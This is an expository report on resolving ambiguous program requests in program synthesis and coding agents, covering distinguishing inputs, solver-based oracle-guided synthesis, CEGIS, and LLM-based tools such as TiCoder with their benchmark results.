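# Clarifying what a program should do: distinguishing inputs and clarifying questions in program synthesis and coding agents

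## Why one request fits several programs

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. The description may be a logical formula, a handful of input-output examples or a sentence of English. Programming by example is meant for people who know what they want but cannot code it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) mentions a linguist who knows how a sentence of her native language should be segmented but cannot program the tool to do it. The best-known product of programming by example is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a text transformation from examples. With large language models (LLMs), it has become common to ask for code in a plain sentence. Coding agents, systems in which a language model also edits files and runs commands, start from such requests too.

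A formula can specify a program's behaviour exactly, but few people write formulas. Examples and sentences are usually less exact. *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019), a paper on generating database queries, identifies both as especially likely to fit several programs that behave differently. A *candidate program* is one that fits everything the user has said so far. The *intended program* is the one whose behaviour the user wants, even if the user couldn't write it down. It may not be among the candidates the system has found.

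### Removing the duplicates from a list

At least four programs fit the request "remove the duplicates from a list". The table shows their outputs on three short lists.

| Candidate program | [3,1,3,2] | [1,1,2] | [1,2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first occurrence of each value | [3,1,2] | [1,2] | [1,2,3] |
| Keep the last occurrence of each value | [1,3,2] | [1,2] | [1,2,3] |
| Keep one of each value and sort the result | [1,2,3] | [1,2] | [1,2,3] |
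| Drop every value that occurs more than once | [1,2] | [2] | [1,2,3] |

Python libraries offer all four behaviours. In pandas, a library for tables of data, the function for this job has a setting to keep the first occurrence (the default), the last, or none. The documentation shows all three options applied to a column of animals that contains "llama" three times, and each produces a different column. The matching function in NumPy, a library for numerical work, returns the unique elements in sorted order. Presumably each behaviour was built because enough programmers wanted it.

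A *distinguishing input* is an input on which at least two candidate programs give different outputs. The list [3,1,3,2] is an especially good one because all four candidates give different outputs, so a user can pick one candidate by writing down the right output. On [1,1,2], only the program that drops every repeated value gives a different output from the rest. The list [1,2,3] has no duplicates, so all four programs give the same output.

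It is easy to choose a poor input without noticing. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same request as an example of ambiguity, but add that the remaining elements must keep their original order. They give two readings and show that on [1,2,2,3,4,4,5] one returns [1,3,5] and the other [1,2,3,4,5]. Keeping the last occurrence of each element also fits their wording, and it returns [1,2,3,4,5] on that list too because the copies are adjacent, so a user who confirmed that output would still not have said which copy to keep.

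Yang and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which a request R is ambiguous for code generation only when it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, whose expected outputs differ on some input x, so that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x). This report calls such an x a distinguishing input. Two pieces of code that return the same output on every input count as one program, however different they look, so the user doesn't have to choose between them.

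Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an input exists for two programs. Chan and Cotterell therefore use an approximation, treating programs as equivalent if they agree on every input in a finite sample. If the sample held only [1,1,2] and [1,2,3], three of the four programs in the table would be treated as equivalent.

### Why more tests do not close the gap

Here, a test is an input paired with its correct output. Suppose the user supplies all three lists from the table as tests, with the outputs produced by keeping the first occurrence. These tests rule out the other three rows. But a program that keeps the first occurrence on every list except [7], for which it returns an empty list, still passes all three. So do programs that are wrong only on [8], only on [9], and so on through the integers. A fourth test, [7] → [7], eliminates just one of these programs.

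The same construction works against any finite set of tests, as long as infinitely many inputs remain untested. Changing a passing program's output on an untested input gives a different program that still passes every test. So, as Chan and Cotterell put it, a finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that diverge on unseen inputs.

Nobody wants the program that fails on [7], but to rule it out without a test, a system needs a preference among programs that comes from outside the tests. This is usually a *prior*, a probability given to each candidate program before the user has answered anything. A good prior gives the silly programs negligible probability, but it cannot do the same for the programs in the table, since a sensible person might have meant any of them. The table also doesn't include every sensible candidate. For example, a program that deletes a value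 only when it directly follows an equal value returns [1,2] on [1,1,2], as three of the four in the table do, and leaves [3,1,3,2] unchanged.

### Ambiguity and missing information

"Remove the duplicates" leaves choices open in two ways. One is *ambiguity*, where the user's words have several readings. "Duplicates" can mean the surplus copies or every value that has a copy. The other is *missing information*. Even if "duplicates" means the surplus copies, nothing in the wording determines which copy to keep or how to order the result.

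*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 419 programming tasks with details removed, contains a purer case of ambiguity. One task asks for the square of A + B, where A and B are positive integers. This could mean (A+B)² or A²+B. With A = 2 and B = 3, the results are 25 and 7. The two readings give different results for every permitted input, so any test would have shown which one was meant.

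Yang and colleagues give an equally clear example of missing information, a request for the product of a number's digits where the intended program multiplies only the odd digits. For 3526, the intended program returns 15, while a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180. "The digits" can't be read as "the odd digits", so a careful programmer would confidently write the wrong program, and ten careful programmers would probably all write the same wrong one.

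Methods that look for disagreement among candidate programs can detect an open choice only if the sampled programs resolve it differently. If the user leaves something out and every sampled program fills the gap with the same default, these methods miss the omission.

Researchers differ on whether missing information counts as ambiguity. Yang and colleagues call it "vagueness" and count it as one of four kinds of ambiguity, along with words, grammatical structures and phrases that have several meanings. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) treats ambiguity and incompleteness as separate categories and adds a third, inconsistency, where parts of a request contradict each other. It illustrates all three with a function that adds 1 to each element of a list. The ambiguous version reads "incremented by a number"; the incomplete version stops after "incremented" and omits the examples; in the inconsistent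 version, the text specifies 1 but the examples add 2.

Whether a request is ambiguous depends on everything in it, including the tests, as well as its wording. One problem that Wu and Fard made ambiguous for their benchmark still includes the original example, in which [1,2,3] becomes [2,3,4], which shows that the number to add is 1. They often found that vague wording alone didn't create a real question, because the examples or the function's signature gave the answer away. In those cases they resorted to adding a wrong alternative beside the right one, such as "descendingly or ascendingly".

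Fang and colleagues sort the unstated details in their tasks into ten types, each with a sample question. Several apply directly to the list of duplicates. One could ask what to return when nothing remains (edge cases) or when two items count as equal (comparison rules), for instance whether "Llama" duplicates "llama". Their type "behavior" includes whether an operation should change the original object or return a new one, and pandas has a separate setting for that. Comparing returned lists may never reveal this choice, since a program can return the right list and still overwrite the user's data.

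Reports about existing software often leave out information about an error, rather than a choice between behaviours. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 underspecified issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects. In 65% of them, the missing information concerned the error itself, such as the error message or a trace of where the code crashed. The user may have this information on the screen, but showing them a sample input and asking for the right output would not recover it.

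Yang and colleagues found that language models wrote conflicting programs more often when requests were unclear. They rewrote each of 1,304 clear tasks in four ambiguous versions, sampled five programs per request from each model, and counted the pairs of programs whose results differed on at least one test. On the part of the benchmark built from HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. Some pairs conflicted even on clear requests. Programs also disagree when one of them has a bug, so disagreement is an imperfect sign of an unclear request. The models tested are old by now, released between March 2023 and January 2025.

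### Questions, and who answers them

The remaining choices are the user's to make, and a system can put them to the user in two forms.

An *input question* shows the user a concrete input and asks either for the right output (what should [3,1,3,2] become?) or whether a given output is right (should [3,1,3,2] become [3,1,2]?). A "yes" to the second question leaves one of the four candidates and a "no" leaves three, so judging outputs can take more rounds than supplying them, but each round is less work for the user. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that supports both kinds of question. In the paper's example, a user requests a function that accepts lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, and has exactly two sequences in mind. Only some candidates accept "aa_bb_cc", so TiCoder shows that string with the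 output True, and the user answers "fail". The user can also answer "pass", or "undefined" for inputs that the function was never meant to handle, such as a negative number given to a square-root function. In a variant, a user who answers "fail" also types the correct output.

Fakhoury and colleagues see a trade-off between asking the user for a pass-or-fail answer and asking the user to type the output. Pass-or-fail answers take the user little effort and also work for tests that are not simple input-output pairs, such as a check that the last item placed on a stack is the first to come off. When the user types the output, the system does not need the language model to guess it correctly.

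A *worded question* is a clarifying question in natural language about how the program should behave in general. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, in which the system is asked to sort a list and asks whether the order should be ascending or descending. For the duplicates, a system could ask, "When a value occurs more than once, should the first copy stay, the last copy, or none?" The answer covers every list, whereas an answer about [3,1,3,2] covers only that list and leaves the system to generalise.

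The *oracle* is whoever or whatever answers the system's questions. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) defines the term broadly, as a possibly opaque component that a solver can query in a fixed way. The oracle may be a person, an existing implementation that the system can run but not read, or a model used in place of a person.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most large ones use a *simulated user*, a reference program or language model that knows the hidden intent and answers in the person's place. Fakhoury and colleagues run the benchmark's reference solution on the chosen input. This works for input questions, but a reference solution cannot answer questions asked in words, so Fang and colleagues store a written answer for each detail they deleted and use GPT-4o to decide whether a question matches one of the stored questions.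 If it does, the simulated user gives the stored answer. Otherwise, it replies that there is no ambiguity on that point. GPT-4o's matches agreed strongly with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89). Both set-ups simulate an idealised user who is always available and always remembers correctly what the program was for.

The usual score in these experiments is *pass@1*, the share of tasks on which the first program passes the hidden tests. When researchers sample n programs for a task and c of them pass, they estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this is c/n. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 52.5% when requests were complete. When requests were incomplete, it scored 41.1%, even though it could ask the simulated user questions before writing code.

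The argument about [7] also applies to Pass@1, because the hidden tests are finite and a program can pass them all without being the intended one.

Models can also do worse on unclear requests for reasons other than the lack of clarity. One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* asks for a shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the editors deleted the sample showing that ABC should give ABCBA. The model then appended the whole reversed string, which doubles the middle letter. But the request still contained the word "shortest", so this looks like an ordinary mistake that the sample would have prevented. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' results on one subset, GPT-4 lost about 29 points of pass@1 under every kind of ambiguity, while none of the other five models lost much more than 10. Such a uniform drop in a single model suggests that something besides ambiguity contributed.

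### Where researchers part

One approach has the system find a distinguishing input and ask the user about it. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) notes that without such help, the user has to discover where the program goes wrong, and even a heavily engineered system may need as many as seven examples. Mu and colleagues instead have the system ask questions in words. A third approach has the system decide without asking. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) score each candidate partly by whether a rational person who wanted that program would have chosen the examples given. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) acknowledges that ranking the candidates helps a great deal but considers it an incomplete solution.

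Much of the dispute is about how many questions it takes to reach the intended program and how often people answer them wrongly. Researchers also haven't settled whether to ask about concrete inputs or to ask general questions. Several participants in the user study for *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) became extremely frustrated when they could not rule out an unwanted operation using examples alone, which counts against relying only on inputs. For coding agents, another question is whether they ask at all when a request is incomplete. It is also unclear whether asking prevents an *overfitted program*, one that passes the tests it was given but differs from the intended program on other inputs.

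## Asking about an input on which two programs disagree

*Interactive Program Synthesis*, by Vu Le and colleagues, explains why users struggle to find a program's mistakes on their own. Users can check every output by eye in a short spreadsheet, but in a long one this is tedious or impossible. John Walkenbach, who writes textbooks on Excel, warned that many FlashFill users would look at a few cells and assume the rest had worked. Reading the program is not much easier. A Microsoft-certified expert wrote of a program from a related tool, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." The system, however, has the candidate programs and can compute where they differ.

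People who favour distinguishing inputs therefore want the system to find the input and the user to supply only the output. An answer such as "6 gives 4" has one meaning, while a sentence describing the rule may have several. A machine can check a candidate program against the answer by running the program once. The answer also stays correct if someone later rewrites the program, so it can be kept as a test. In a sufficiently restricted language, the questions end once a solver proves that all the programs that still fit the answers behave identically.

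All of this assumes that the answers are right. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) explicitly assumes an oracle that answers every query correctly.

### Finding the input with a solver

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) gave an algorithm for building programs without loops from a library of components. Components are small operations such as subtraction or bitwise AND, which returns a 1 in each position where two binary numbers both have a 1. Each component is on its own line and takes its inputs from the program's input or from earlier lines. Finding a program means choosing the order of the components and where each one gets its inputs.

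The method describes the wiring with integers, which *Oracle Guided Program Synthesis* (Padhye and Aldrich, 2021) calls location variables. The integer for a component's output is the line the component is on. The integer for a component's input is the line that supplies the value, or 0 if the value is the program's own input. For example, five integers determine the whole program that computes a = x − 1 on line 1 and returns a AND x on line 2. The subtraction has 1 for its output and 0 for its input, and the AND has 2 for its output and 1 and 0 for its inputs.

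Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, sets out the constraints on these integers and on the values that pass along the wires:

- No two components share a line, and every component reads only from lines before its own.
- Two variables with the same location have the same value.
- Each component's output matches its definition, so the subtraction's output equals its input minus 1.

The formula also fixes the program's input and output for each example. The values on the wires differ between examples, but the location variables stay the same because a single program has to fit all the examples. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of components, while the size of the wiring formula grows only quadratically.

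The search itself falls to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. Write P_W for the program with wiring W, and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the examples so far. Each round has two queries:

1. Find a valid wiring W such that P_W(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.
2. Keep that W, and find another valid wiring W′ and an input x such that P_W′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, but P_W′(x) ≠ P_W(x).

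The x from the second query is the distinguishing input. The oracle gives the correct output y for x, and the system adds (x, y) to the examples and starts the next round. Since P_W and P_W′ give different outputs on x, any answer eliminates at least one of them. The loop therefore terminates if the library is finite.

Suppose the library has two components, one that subtracts 1 and one that computes a bitwise AND, and the user wants to turn off the rightmost 1 in a binary number. The user first gives the example that 5 becomes 4 (101 becomes 100 in binary). In *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs*, Gulwani, Jha and colleagues list the six ways to wire these components when the program returns the result of its last line.

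| Line 1 | Line 2 (returned) | Equivalent to | Output on 5 | Output on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = x AND x | a − 1 | x − 1 | 4 | 5 |
| a = x AND x | x − 1 | x − 1 | 4 | 5 |
| a = x − 1 | x AND x | x | 5 | 6 |
| a = x − 1 | a AND a | x − 1 | 4 | 5 |
| a = x − 1 | a AND x | x AND (x − 1) | 4 | 4 |
| a = x − 1 | x AND a | x AND (x − 1) | 4 | 4 |

The six wirings have only three distinct behaviours, and the first example rules out the program that returns x unchanged. The solver might then pick x − 1 as its first program, find x AND (x − 1) as a second, and return 6 as an input on which they disagree. The user wants binary 110 to become 100, so they answer 4. That leaves the programs in the last two rows, which behave identically on every input, so the second query now fails and the loop ends.

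Harder tasks take more rounds. Suppose the user wants to turn off the rightmost unbroken string of 1s, so that 01011 becomes 01000. In one run with a larger library, the loop starts from that example and finds (x + 1) AND (x − 1) and (x + 1) AND x. They differ on 00000, where the first returns 00001 and the second returns 00000, and the user's answer of 00000 rules out the first. The second program is also wrong, since it turns off a string of 1s only at the right end of the number, but it gives the correct outputs for the next two questions, 00101 and 01111. It fails on 00110, which should become 00000. After two more questions, the loop ends with (((x − 1) OR x) + 1) AND x. By then the user has given the outputs for seven of the 32 possible five-bit inputs.

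The second query can return any input on which the two programs differ, not necessarily the one that would eliminate the most candidates. Choosing among questions is a separate problem.

### When no second program remains

If the first query has no solution, no program in the library fits the examples, and the system can report this. If the second query has no solution, every program in the library that fits the examples gives the same output as P_W on every possible input. Chan and Cotterell's approximation establishes only the much weaker result that the programs agree on a finite sample of inputs.

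It still doesn't prove that P_W is the intended program. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on combining learning from examples with logical deduction, states that the method returns a correct program if the library can express one equivalent to the intended program. Otherwise, it may report that nothing fits or return a program that fits every example but is wrong.

Removing AND from the library above is enough to produce the second outcome. When the system starts again from "5 gives 4", the only program left is x − 1, which fits the example. No other program in the library disagrees with it, so the system asks no questions and returns x − 1, which is wrong on 6.

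For this reason the method ends with a validation oracle, which checks whether the one remaining program is correct. If it isn't, and the earlier answers were right, the library must be insufficient. The intended program fits all the right answers, so if the library contained it, the second query would have returned it as an alternative to P_W. More questions about inputs won't help, and somebody has to add components to the library.

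Jha and Seshia note that the method needs this correctness check only sparingly, once a single program fits the examples. This works well when the validation oracle is a formal verifier, but if the oracle is a person, the final step requires them to approve a whole program, which users find hard. Distinguishing inputs reduce how often the person has to do this, but the approval is still needed if the library might be too small.

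### Recovering disguised code

Jha and colleagues demonstrated the method on bit-manipulating programs like the ones above and on deobfuscation, which recovers readable code from a program deliberately made hard to read. Malware writers obfuscate their programs to slow down analysts. An obfuscated program is a complete description of what it does, but it may contain constructs that make logical analysis difficult. It is still easy to run, so the method uses it as the oracle, running it on each distinguishing input and recording the output.

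*Sciduction* gives two examples of simplifying an obfuscated program. The first program swaps the source and destination addresses of a network message through nested conditions, and the recovered version does it in three lines. The second multiplies a number by 45 inside a loop controlled by several flags. The recovered version replaces the loop with four lines that add y to 4y to get 5y, then add 5y to 40y. Recovering each program took less than half a second. The number of runs needed depends on what the program computes, and adding more layers of obfuscation does not increase it. The deobfuscation tasks tried took few rounds.

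These conditions favour the method, because a running program used as the oracle gives every output correctly and with almost no effort, and it handles meaningless-looking inputs as easily as familiar ones. The deobfuscation results are good evidence that the solver can find useful inputs quickly, but they don't show how well the loop works when a person has to work out each output.

### The contrast with counterexample-guided synthesis

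*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) also alternates between proposing a program and finding an input, but it starts from a full specification of what the program should do, so nobody has to answer questions. A verifier searches for an input on which the proposed program violates the specification. If it finds one, CEGIS adds this counterexample to the examples and searches for a program again. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the program is correct on every input.

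In CEGIS, the input shows that one program breaks a specification. A distinguishing input shows only that two programs cannot both be right, so an oracle is needed to decide which is wrong.

Gulwani and colleagues used the same wiring with CEGIS in a tool named Brahma. Their formula for turning off the rightmost 1 requires that wherever the input has a 1 with only 0s to its right, the output has a 0 in that position and matches the input everywhere else. The formula doesn't constrain the output for the input 0, which contains no 1, so a verifier would accept any output there. A tool using the distinguishing-input query would instead ask the user about 0 if two candidate programs differed only on that input.

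When a specification exists, CEGIS can solve many synthesis problems without a user. Gulwani and colleagues tested Brahma on 25 bit-manipulation tasks, which took it between one second and 46 minutes each. One existing tool reached a one-hour limit on 9 of the tasks, and another did on 12. But CEGIS calls the verifier in every round, so it suits problems where checking a program is much easier than finding one. Jha and Seshia recommend distinguishing inputs when checking a program against the specification is computationally hard, as with disguised malware.

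Spreadsheet users usually have no specification to give. Programming by example is often a form of CEGIS in which the user replaces the verifier and has to find the counterexamples. This is easy for a solver with a formula but hard for a person with thousands of rows and a half-formed idea of the task. A synthesizer that generates distinguishing inputs takes over this search from the user.

### Asking for less than the whole output

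Ehud Shapiro's *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1983) already had the machine choose the questions. Its debugger starts from a single program that has given a wrong answer, goes back through the procedure calls behind that answer, and asks the user whether their results were right. It looks for a call that returned a wrong result even though every call inside it returned a right one. The fault must then lie in the procedure that was called.

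Suppose a program counts the distinct values in [3,1,3,2] by removing duplicates and taking the length of the result, and it returns 4. The debugger could ask whether removing the duplicates should give [3,1,3,2]. If the user says no, and the steps inside the procedure that removes duplicates were right, then the fault is in that procedure, and the user has located it without reading any code. Shapiro's questions are about concrete values, as in the method of Jha and colleagues, but they locate an error inside one program, while a distinguishing input shows where two programs differ.

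In *Interactive Program Synthesis*, Le and colleagues extend the idea with a "hypothesizer", a component that examines the current candidate programs and generates questions that may be weaker than "what is the output?". It might ask which of several values is right, whether the program should use a particular column, or whether the result is always of a certain type. Any answer becomes a constraint that the next round of synthesis has to satisfy, so a machine can still check the answer to a weaker question.

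Weaker questions make sense when the full output is long. FlashSplit, one of the tools in the paper, divides each line of a log file into fields, and a line may have 50 of them. Typing them all out would be tiresome, so the system can ask whether one position is a boundary, or whether a whole set of proposed boundaries is correct.

In simulations on 77 log-splitting tasks, a user who supplied boundaries in random order and was asked no questions needed 8.81 inputs on average. Asking about single boundaries after the first example reduced the average only to 8.54, and did worse on lines with few fields. Alternating user examples with questions about whole sets reduced it to 6.98, and combining both kinds of question reduced it to 6.90. The kind of question therefore mattered more here than whether the system asked one.

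For FlashFill, Le and colleagues simulated 457 text-transformation tasks. In the baseline, the user read down the rows and corrected the first wrong output. In the other condition, the system asked about the outputs on selected rows of the user's data until it estimated that the remaining ambiguity was too small to justify another question. It stopped with a wrong program on only 2 tasks. On 113 tasks it asked more questions than necessary, usually one extra.

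The saving in effort was modest: from the paper's counts, the user had to inspect an average of about 1.32 rows, down from 1.45. The user inspected fewer rows on 113 tasks, more on 71, and the same number on 273. The benefit to real users could be larger, because they sometimes overlook a wrong row and the baseline user never did. But Le and colleagues set the stopping threshold at the mean score over the same 457 tasks, so the low error rate might not carry over to new ones.

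### Where the guarantee ends

FlashFill also stops asking questions without the proof that ends the loop of Jha and colleagues. The set of candidates can be enormous (tools of this kind handle up to 10⁵⁰ programs at once), so the system compares the outputs of a sample of 2,000 and can miss a rival program outside it. It stops when a score falls below a threshold, and another program that fits the answers may still exist.

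To prove that no distinguishing input exists, a solver must be able to compare every program in the language on every input. Jha and colleagues make this possible by allowing conditions but not loops, and by using a finite library of operations that the solver understands. A later version of the CEGIS method, in *Synthesis of Loop-Free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011), uses each component at most once, so a library for a program that subtracts twice needs two copies of subtraction. Whoever assembles the library has to guess what the unknown program will need, and err on the side of including too much.

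Recursive functions already cause trouble for solvers. Polgreen and colleagues gave the solver CVC4 a recursive definition of a prime number and asked it for three primes whose product is 76 (2, 2 and 19). CVC4 failed, but their solver, which could run a primality test as an outside oracle, found the factors in under a second. But running a function does not in general prove that two programs agree on every input, so a system for a general-purpose language such as Python can usually only compare a limited number of candidates on a limited number of inputs.

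## Asking the user to approve tests written by a language model

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of TiCoder, which uses a language model to write many Python programs for the user's request and, separately, many tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program. If one program passes a test and another fails it, the test's input is a distinguishing input. TiCoder then asks the user about the test that splits the programs most evenly.

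Nobody has to assemble a library of components or translate Python into logic, but the solver's guarantee is gone.

### Scoring the tests

In the experiments, the model writes 100 programs and 50 tests for each task. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's outputs vary, is fairly high at 0.8, because a more varied set of programs is more likely to include a correct one. To get tests before any program exists, TiCoder gives the model the function's name and description, an empty body, and then the start of a test to complete.

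Let G⁺ be the remaining programs that pass a test t, and G⁻ those that fail it. The test's score is

s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|),

or 0 if both groups are empty. A score of 1 means that either answer removes half of these programs. A score of 0 means that no two of them disagree. Programs that crash on the test count in neither group.

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. If the user answers "pass", TiCoder removes every program that gives a different output. If the user answers "fail", it removes every program that gives the output shown. If the user also types the correct output, it removes every program that doesn't return that output. If the user answers "undefined", it removes nothing. After a fixed number of rounds, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

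Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with the function that should accept exactly two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore. In the table below, the inputs "aa_bb_cc" and "aa_bb" come from the paper, and "Aa_bb" is added for illustration.

| Program | "Aa_bb" gives True | "aa_bb_cc" gives True | "aa_bb" gives True |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lets the first sequence start with a capital | pass | pass | pass |
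| B: allows more than two sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| C: the intended program | fail | fail | pass |
| Score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Asking about the last test would be a waste, since all three programs pass it. The other two tests have the same score, but one is more useful to this user. Rejecting "aa_bb_cc" removes A and B and leaves the intended program, C, whereas rejecting "Aa_bb" removes only A, so TiCoder needs a second question to separate B from C. The score can't break the tie because that would require knowing the user's answer in advance.

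This example also shows a weakness in the final ranking. Before the user answers, program A ranks first because it passes all three tests, and the intended program ranks last. The same model writes the programs and the tests, so a misreading that is common among the programs is likely to be common among the tests too.

Ignoring crashes can also make a poor question look good. For one MBPP task, 8 of 80 distinct programs passed a test that the empty list should give 0, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test for that task. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, because it divides by zero, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and TiCoder removed none of the programs.

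TiCoder uses the same score when the user types outputs, although typed outputs can split the programs into more than two groups. Of the four programs for removing duplicates, one passes the test that [3,1,3,2] gives [3,1,2], and three pass the test that [1,1,2] gives [1,2]. Both tests score 1/3, but typing the output for [3,1,3,2] would identify one of the four programs, while typing [1,2] for [1,1,2] would leave three.

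The quality of a test also depends on the output the model guessed. If no program returns that output, every program fails the test and it scores 0, however good the input is. Lahiri and colleagues therefore add a test for every output that the sampled programs return on each input. For [3,1,3,2], this would produce four tests, one for each candidate. Leaving out this step lowered pass@1 after five questions from 85.9% to 81.8% on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks meant for entry-level programmers.

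### What the simulated answers achieved

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 427 MBPP tasks and the 164 tasks of HumanEval, from which they removed the example outputs. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives some of these results as percentages of tasks. The last column is the percentage for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

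| Model and benchmark | No questions | One pass/fail question | Five pass/fail questions | Five questions, outputs supplied | Right program in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.13 | 81.56 | 83.70 | 85.79 | 87.35 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.72 | 76.10 | 79.49 | 82.54 | 89.02 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B, MBPP | 28.32 | 50.27 | 69.58 | 80.42 | 84.74 |
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.41 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 48.12 | 43.55 |

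For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, the first question added 14 points and the next four added 2 more. Supplying outputs added only another 2 points after five questions. Supplying them helped the small CodeGen models much more, probably because those models were worse at guessing outputs. The abstract gives an average gain of 45.97 points across all models, but the gains in the paper's full results table average about 33.5 points, even with five questions and supplied outputs.

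The "no questions" column is a weak baseline because it gives the success rate of a program drawn at random from a deliberately varied sample. Lahiri and colleagues included a fairer comparison in their earlier experiments with Codex, an OpenAI model for code. On MBPP, a random draw scored 48.2%, and asking one question raised this to 70.7%. But Codex scored 61.6% without any question when they set the temperature to 0 and took its single answer, so more than half of the apparent gain did not require a question.

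They also compared TiCoder with CodeT, which ranks programs and tests by their agreement with each other and never asks the user. CodeT scored 63.7% on MBPP, 7 points below TiCoder with one question. On HumanEval, CodeT scored 58.5% and TiCoder scored 55.3% with one question, but TiCoder scored higher than CodeT after a second question.

TiCoder's method of choosing which test to show affected its score more than any other component. When it asked about random tests instead, its score after five questions fell from 85.9% to 71.9% on MBPP and from 84.5% to 57.8% on HumanEval. The first test shown was correct for 61% of MBPP tasks and 73% of HumanEval tasks, and users could keep these correct tests to check later versions of the code.

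### Why these figures are an upper bound

The reference program that answers the questions in these experiments always returns the right output, even one that a person would find hard to work out, such as the hundredth prime number. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what real users would gain. In their study with programmers, some participants gave wrong outputs for edge cases.

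If the user wrongly answers "fail" even once, TiCoder removes every program that gives the right output, including every correct program in the pool, and later answers can't restore them.

The simulated user also has an answer for every input on which the reference program runs, including inputs that a real user may never have thought about. If the reference program happens to return an empty string for a strange input, that output counts as the user's intent in the experiment, even if the person who wrote the request would have said they didn't care.

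### Tests in the prompt

Users who already have tests could put them in the request and skip the questions. Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-32k. On MBPP, including one test raised pass@1 from 67.13% to 78.26%, and including all of them raised it to 80.88%. Asking one pass/fail question gave a slightly higher 81.56%. The difference was larger on HumanEval, where including all the tests gave 70.39% and asking one question gave 76.10%.

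The tests in the prompt were the same ones that graded the programs. Even with every MBPP test in the prompt, the model wrote a program that failed at least one of them about 19% of the time, and running the tests would have caught all of these failures. When the model wrote five programs per task with all the tests in the prompt, at least one passed on 91.58% of the tasks, and a user could find it by running the tests. That rate is well above what TiCoder achieved with five questions. The experiment is good evidence for running tests as well as showing them to the model, but it gives users who already have good tests little reason to answer questions instead.

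Most users don't have such tests, of course, and TiCoder is meant for them.

### When no sampled program is right

TiCoder's final list is always a subset of the programs it started with. If none of them is right, the user's correct answers can only remove wrong programs, leaving either another wrong program at the top or an empty list. GPT-4-32k wrote no passing program in 100 attempts for 12.65% of MBPP tasks, so no choice of questions could have solved those tasks. CodeGen-6B appears to exceed this limit in the table, scoring 48.12% on HumanEval although only 43.55% of the tasks had a right program in the pool. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different sample.

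A model can write a program that has no programming errors but isn't what the user intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, for which a typical model keeps one copy of each number. If all 100 programs do that, every test scores 0 and TiCoder cannot rank the questions. A user who wanted every copy of a repeated number removed might still see a test that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] and reject it. TiCoder would then remove all its programs. The user would know that the model had misunderstood but would have no program to use.

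Sampling more programs helps only if the model sometimes writes a correct one, and adding tests to the prompt can help more. When GPT-4-32k had all the tests in its prompt, at least one of five programs was correct on 91.58% of MBPP tasks, compared with 87.35% for 100 programs written without the tests. A user's answer can therefore be more useful in a new prompt than as a filter on programs already written.

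### Writing new programs after each answer

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use answers in both ways. Each round has the following steps:

1. The model writes a set of programs, and the system keeps only those that agree with all the answers so far.
2. The model suggests five questions. Each is either a test to confirm or reject, or an input for which the user should give the output.
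3. The system runs the programs on each question and chooses the one with the highest information gain, treating the sampled programs as equally likely.
4. The user answers, and the system adds the result to the function's description as an example.
5. The model writes new programs from the longer description.

A program missing from the first sample can therefore appear in a later one. The score also counts each distinct output separately, so for the four programs that remove duplicates, asking for the output on [3,1,3,2] would rank above asking for it on [1,1,2].

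Kobalczyk and colleagues selected 48 tasks from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a collection of harder competition problems. They left out tasks the models already solved almost every time. A reference program answered four questions per task. The table shows the percentage of newly written programs that passed the hidden tests. "Unselected" means the system asked the model's question without comparing it with others.

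| Model and benchmark | No questions | Confirm a test, unselected | Confirm a test, selected | Give the output, unselected | Give the output, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HumanEval | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
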